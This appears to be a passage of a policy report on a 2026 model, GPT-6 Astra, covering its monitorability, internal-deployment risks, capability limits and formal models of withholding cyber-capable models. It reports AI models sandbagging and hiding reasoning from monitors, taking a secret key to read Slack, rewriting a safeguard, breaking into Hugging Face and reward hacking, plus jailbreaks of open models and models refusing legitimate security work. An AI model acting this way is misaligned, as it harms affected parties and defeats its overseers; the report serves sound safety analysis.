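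Every system in the institute's test was simulated, and Astra often suspected this, so it might behave better when the targets are real. But models from another developer had previously gone out of bounds after deciding that their real surroundings were simulated. The institute's result also limits what OpenAI's honeypot test can show. Astra attacked nothing in the honeypot test, but OpenAI had planted only two kinds of target, and a slightly different test by outsiders found the behaviour OpenAI was looking for.

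### Admitted weaknesses and corrections

OpenAI's main admission was that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Astra wrote less of this reasoning and could control it better when told to. It often escaped detection when told to do badly on a test and hide the fact. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the long reasoning needed for complex tasks, and monitors that also checked the model's actions caught most sabotage.

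The framework relies on tests to show when a model has crossed a threshold, so OpenAI might rate a future model too low if it deliberately underperformed. The Codex result is also less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour partly from the chain of thought. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could have come from Astra writing down less. OpenAI answered that monitorability fell mainly when testers told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra respected restrictions more often overall.

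Astra also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, doing so in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the tasks in which either model did so were left out, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. In Apollo's tests, the rate at which Astra mentioned that it might be in a test reached 50.6% at the highest level of reasoning, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

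On 9 September, six days after the launch began, OpenAI revised the system card. It explained which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test related to the Hugging Face breach. It added that a lack of failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. It also clarified that it could count a model's thoughts about being graded only when the model wrote them down, and removed a confusing chart. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, had reported that serious flags halved, without the warning about test awareness that now follows that result in the card.

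A second revision on 22 September corrected Astra's scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly. OpenAI dated and explained each change, and none reversed a main finding, but the caveats would have been more useful on 3 September, when people were deciding how far to trust the model.

### Models that staff think nobody should release

By the autumn, OpenAI had a stronger model than Astra. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

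The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. The most advanced models had also hidden or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others feared that executives would put profit first.

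OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common the view is at companies with thousands of employees. People who are worried also have more reason to talk to a journalist. But public evidence supports parts of the account. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". In Astra's system card, OpenAI had described similar problems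 with monitoring.

Companies can also release a model to a limited group, an option between internal use and general availability. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, only selected users could try it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first among models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), but for a time most people could not use the model to check that ranking.

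### Why keeping a model inside leaves risks

Withholding a model prevents outsiders from misusing it, unless someone steals the weights or gets in through a partner. The developer's staff still use it, and so do automated agents that write code and run experiments, often close to the company's most sensitive systems. In one simulated task, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it rewrote a safeguard so that unreviewed code could go live. At the rate OpenAI measured, a million internal tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

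Testing has its own risks, because evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The models that broke into Hugging Face were working on the hacking tasks in ExploitGym, in an OpenAI test with weaker safeguards than the company applied to customers at the time. OpenAI believes the customer safeguards would have prevented the breach.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. None of the people affected had agreed to take part, and a rule about public release would not have protected them.

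OpenAI responded by treating internal deployment more like a release. Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and at first only some of them could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alarm was of the most serious kind, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't.

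An hour is a long time for a model that can attack an operating system in less than twelve hours. By November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. It also trained models without an internet connection and stopped work automatically if monitors detected that a model had gone online. The 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the instruction, so quick detection matters at least as much.

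Outsiders also learn less about a model that a lab keeps inside. A launch normally brings a system card and gives many people a chance to find faults. The public learned of the British institute's test of Astra, for instance, from the system card. A developer can publish as much about a withheld model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but has less commercial reason to. The company alone benefits from a withheld model's research and coding ability. It could use the model to build a stronger one while the public still judged the company's progress by an older product.

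Releasing a model that staff cannot control would be worse than keeping it internal, since far more people would run it with far less supervision. It is safer to keep such a model inside the company and limit what it can do and connect to, or not to train it. Axios' sources described a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the company and customers get products for particular fields, much as OpenAI had suggested in 2025.

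### Should companies agree on a limit?

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

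Such a limit would apply to a model's ability whether or not the model was released, so it would cover the internal models that rules about release miss. It would also make pausing less risky. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to its competitors, but it would lose much less if they had to pause at the same point. But the limit would bind only those who agreed to it, and OpenAI expects developers around the world, including makers of open models, to approach today's best systems. A limit set just above OpenAI's current models could also protect its lead.

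Developers would need a common way to measure ability. A week earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. This is the measure of how badly a model predicts text that Connor Leahy used to compare his copy of GPT-2 with the original. It follows directly from the model's average loss, L:

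perplexity = e^L

A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3. Developers could agree not to go below a certain perplexity without new safeguards. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, so a company might be able to tell before a training run whether the model would fall below that limit.

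Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the question, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Evidence from GPT-4 supports the first objection. Its loss followed a smooth curve, but some of its abilities didn't, and tools later made it far more useful in chemistry without any change to the model.

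Kaplan also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable. Axios' sources also blamed this kind of training for teaching models to cheat. Perplexity might still serve as an early warning alongside tests of hacking, biology and research ability. But someone would have to notice if a model deliberately failed those tests, and OpenAI's results with Astra suggest that the company cannot yet guarantee this.

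## How long to hold a model back: two formal models

Anthropic gave defenders a nine-week head start with Mythos Preview and OpenAI gave them a few days with GPT-6 Astra, but neither company published a calculation behind its choice. Two papers that first appeared in July 2026 offer ways to calculate the length of a head start. One finds the best length for defenders in a race against attackers, and the other examines how soon each side could get a comparable model elsewhere.

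### A race between patch and exploit

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, describe a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses a window, W, the number of rounds for which only the defender has the new model. A round represents about a week, and the game lasts 48 rounds. The developer has three kinds of policy:

- Public release (W = 0) gives both sides the new model at once.
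- Pre-release (W from 1 to 48) gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker after W rounds.
- Embargo leaves both sides with the previous model throughout.

The defender and the attacker then compete over one or more software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. Each side attempts one step per round, and its AI model determines the chance of success. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also identify the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

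An attacker with a working exploit can use it in every remaining round. Each use does 1 unit of damage while nobody has the patch, and less as users install it. Landolt and colleagues used 63 days as the average time software companies take to fix a known flaw, so in the game a patch reaches about another 11% of users each round and everyone after nine rounds.

The developer tries to maximise

payoff = defender welfare − c × (rounds withheld from the attacker)

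Defender welfare is a negative number that combines the expected damage with a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The constant c is the penalty for one round of delay, and an embargo counts as 48 rounds. Landolt and colleagues worked backwards from the last round to find each side's best play under every possible window, then chose the window with the highest payoff.

### A worked example

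A step that succeeds with probability p in each round takes 1/p rounds on average, so a step with a one-in-four chance takes four rounds. The expected time for a series of steps is the sum of 1/p for each of them. Landolt and colleagues give these chances for two Claude models:

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
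| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds, to get a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus one round to ship, or about 10.2 rounds, so the attacker is ready three weeks before the patch ships. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 rounds, and the defender ships first by about a week and a half. Even then, only about 17% of users have the patch when the attacker is ready, so the head start reduces the damage but does not prevent it.

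The same sums for all five models in the study, with both sides using the same one, give this pattern:

| Model on both sides | Attacker ready (rounds) | Patch shipped (rounds) | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | Defender, by 4.6 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 | Defender, by 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | Attacker, by 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 |
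| Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 |

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but in their own figures the defender still finishes first with the two weakest models. The attacker moves ahead because the chance of writing an exploit rises 6.5-fold from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the chance of writing a patch rises about 3.4-fold. The advantage therefore also depends on a judgment that AI has improved faster at attack than at defence.

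### Why the best window was 24 rounds

When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6 for the whole game, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and defender welfare rose to −9.47.

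But keeping the attacker behind for the whole game also means paying for 48 rounds of delay. With two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 per round, the best window was 24 rounds, or about 168 days:

| Window | Defender welfare | Cost of delay | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (public release) | −13.22 | 0 | −13.22 |
| 24 rounds | −9.74 | 1.20 | −10.94 |
| 48 rounds | −9.47 | 2.40 | −11.87 |

Almost all the benefit comes in the first half of the game. The second 24 rounds improve welfare by only 0.27 but cost 1.20. With a single flaw, the best window is 12 rounds.

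Landolt and colleagues also varied the success chances at random, 150 times for each of four successive model upgrades. A pre-release window of some length was best in 80% to 95% of these trials, most often for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. They think this supports giving defenders early access, but not any precise number of days.

### What the 24 weeks depend on

Nobody has measured the chance that a model will write an exploit in a given week. Landolt and colleagues got their figures from a panel of five AI personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, which estimated them from published benchmark results. All five personas ran on GPT-5.1, so they probably shared its blind spots, and the random trials varied the figures only as much as the personas disagreed. The defender's lead in the worked example would vanish if the chance of writing an exploit with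 Opus 4.6 were 0.18 instead of 0.14, a difference of one standard deviation in the panel's estimates for that figure.

The delay cost has even less evidence behind it. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which an intermediate window was best. The length of the window partly reflects that choice. The improvement in welfare is more informative because it does not depend on the delay cost. An improvement of 3.48 over 24 rounds is about 0.145 per round, so if the delay cost per round were higher than that, a 24-round window would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter window might still be better.

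They also assume that the attacker cannot get the new model early, although a few outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. If the attacker got the model at once, welfare would be the same as under public release, and the developer would still lose 1.20 from the delay. If the welfare estimates are roughly right, a 24-round window is better than public release as long as the chance of such a leak is below about two in three.

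The game is also very small, with at most three flaws and one defender who takes one action a week, while Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws. An average defender poorly represents both Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws in a month, and the volunteer maintainers who could not keep up with the reports they received.

Another simplification, that nobody can study a patch until it ships, makes the game's attacker too slow. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested the period between Mozilla publishing a fix and delivering it to Firefox users. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. An attack that could steal files and saved passwords cost about $1,000 in computing. Defenders can therefore lose part of their head start when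 they publish a fix before delivering it.

### When the attacker has another source

Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer decides when the attacker gets a better model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the objection that attackers can also steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or download a competitor's open model. Withholding delays only people without these substitutes, who may include more defenders than serious attackers.

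Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can pursue substitutes. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, some with little money. The developer has four options: control access; give defenders access first and then publish the weights; publish the weights immediately with safeguards; or publish them immediately with almost no safeguards. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 matches none of the last three, because Anthropic did not publish the weights.

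The chance that group i has an adequate substitute by time t, in years, is

P = 1 − e^(−λ_i t)

Here λ_i is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and the group's average wait is 1/λ_i years. The rates for independent routes add. Suppose an adversary would take four years on average to steal the model, a rate of 0.25 per year, and two years to find an equally good open model, a rate of 0.5. The combined rate is 0.75, so the average wait is 16 months.

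Releasing the model immediately gives a group something extra only if it would still have had no substitute. The expected gain at time t is

gain_i = q_i × e^(−λ_i t)

where q_i is how useful the model is to that group. In Commey's illustrative baseline, adversaries wait about 13 months on average (λ = 0.95) and defenders about 17 (λ = 0.70). If the model is equally useful to both, then one year later release has given adversaries 39% of its usefulness and defenders 50%. Opportunistic attackers, who rarely find a substitute, gain nearly all of it.

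Release can also help adversaries more than defenders. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release gives adversaries 82% and defenders 22%. Adversaries can gain more even when they find substitutes faster than defenders do, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Commey uses a simplified version of the model to find the point at which publishing the weights becomes better than controlled access:

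λ* = rθ / (1 − θ)

The discount rate, r, measures how much less a future harm counts than a present one. θ is the net loss from publishing the weights if adversaries had no other source, divided by the harm they could do with the model. If r is Commey's 0.35 and θ is 0.6 (an invented figure), λ* is 0.525. Publication is then better than controlled access if adversaries would otherwise wait less than about 1.9 years for a substitute. However long the wait, controlled access is better if θ is 1 or more, and publication is better if θ is zero or less.

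### Can defenders finish in time?

A head start is useful only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey gives the probability as

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

where μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders finish, λ_S is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the window in years. The baseline value of μ is 2.5, an average of about five months.

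The table applies the formula to two actual windows and to the best windows from the two papers. The last column replaces Commey's 13-month wait with 5.5 months. That is the middle of the range that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 when it compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar hacking ability. The results appeared in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

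| Window | Chance of success, 13-month wait | Chance of success, 5.5-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days (preview of GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8% | 8% |
| 63 days (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 33% | 30% |
| 168 days (Landolt and colleagues) | 58% | 47% |
| 1.72 years (Commey's baseline) | 72% | 53% |

These percentages are illustrations of the formula, not estimates of what happened, because nobody has measured μ or λ_S. Short windows mostly fail because defenders run out of time, while very long ones fail because adversaries find another model. Even an endless window would not do noticeably better than the one in the last row.

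Faster repair helps more than extra time. In the 168-day case with a 13-month wait, doubling the window raises the chance of finishing repairs in time from 58% to 69%, while doubling the speed of repair raises it to 79%. That favours paying for more maintainers, who were the bottleneck in Project Glasswing, over extending the restriction. Slow defenders gain little from any window. If they need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year window gives them an 11% chance of finishing in time.

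### Which policy came out best

Commey compares the four policies by social welfare:

welfare = ∫ e^(−rt) [benefits(t) − harm(t)] dt − I

The integral adds up benefits minus harm over time, discounting later years. The last term, I, is a one-time penalty for irreversible losses, such as those from released weights that nobody can take back.

In the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scored highest, at −1.067, just ahead of immediate open weights with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scored −1.459 and minimally restricted weights scored −1.955. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

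The window is this long partly because the discount rate is high. Publishing safeguarded weights carries a one-time penalty of 0.38, and postponing publication by 1.72 years reduces its present value to 0.21. That reduction of 0.17 cancels out the direct penalty for delay in Commey's formula. The window still has other drawbacks, because the public gets fewer benefits while it waits and adversaries may find a substitute before defenders are protected. A lower discount rate would make the reduction smaller, but Commey kept the rate fixed when varying the other inputs.

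Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Narrower ranges cut the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and wider ones raised it to 32.3%.

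How often controlled access was best depended on the level of opportunistic misuse and the speed of adversaries' substitution. It was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter for substitution to 12.9% in the fastest. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to know how many casual attackers publication would enable at least as much as how fast a foreign intelligence service could copy the model.

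Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove an open model's safeguards but that the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That figure may be too high for some current models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result, but AISI also reported that safeguards had hardly impeded its tests of earlier open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

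### How quickly open models catch up

Most of the evidence on substitutes concerns open-weight models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short hacking tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. For most of 2025, open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. A lag of this length is not new, since two Brown University students copied GPT-2 in about six months in 2019, but the models' abilities are now far more dangerous.

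The gap in release dates differs from the time a particular attacker needs, as Commey shows with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July, made it available immediately through its own service, and published the weights eleven days later. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A state could easily do that, but a small hospital that downloaded the files would have no way to use them.

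A model can also be a substitute for one task and not another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, so it gave attackers some ability to break into small, weakly defended networks. But when tested on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, it never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

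The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. A model trained on another model's answers would learn little about requests that the other model refused. If so, safeguards on a hosted model can slow the spread of its dangerous abilities even when competitors copy its other abilities.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, less than 21 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similarly strong abilities to build complete attacks had arrived. A 24-week window starting on 7 April would have lasted until 22 September, so attackers would have had a partial substitute before it closed, though it is less clear how good a substitute. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on a combined index of hacking tests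 and placed it level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, before Mythos Preview.

Moonshot tried to avoid adding to the problem with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by reducing the hacking material in the training data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot first offered the model on its own service on 23 October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The weights were public by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

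On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Cutting the hacking data may have helped somewhat, but it did not keep K3.1 Pro far behind, perhaps because general skill at coding and long tasks also makes a model better at hacking.

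Competitors' closed models matter too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI noted in June that some sceptics considered the two equal on a range of hacking benchmarks. Attackers would still have had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, so defenders doing routine work could use it in place of Mythos Preview more easily than criminals could.

Restrictions can also delay defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models. Commey recounts that these models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it supports Commey's recommendation that emergency teams keep an approved model they can run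 themselves.

Commey lists six quantities that a real release decision would need and that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how often safeguards block legitimate work. Developers could at least state which attackers they have in mind, but Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that they routinely leave this vague. Zhang proposes that, before any testing begins, developers describe each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

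### Risks outside both models

Neither model includes a race between developers. Landolt and colleagues leave competition for later work, and Commey's model begins after the developer has finished training. OpenAI's forecasters expected the timing and publicity of GPT-4's launch to affect how fast competitors moved. If a dramatic announcement speeds competitors up, substitutes appear sooner and defenders get a shorter head start, so a quiet pre-release might give them more time than a widely publicized one.

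Both papers also treat a model's abilities as known and fixed on the day of release. GPT-4 became much more useful as people found better prompts and tools for it, and attackers could improve an older model in the same way during the window. Raising Opus 4.6's success rate at writing exploits by four percentage points would erase the defender's lead in the worked example. Neither paper counts what a developer learns from public use, the main benefit that OpenAI claims for iterative deployment.

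Some harms need no outside attacker, as the break-in at Hugging Face and GPT-4o's flattery showed. Both formal models also fit software better than biology. A maintainer can often repair a program within weeks, but protecting people against a new pathogen may require a vaccine and take many months, so a 24-week window could end before the defence existed.
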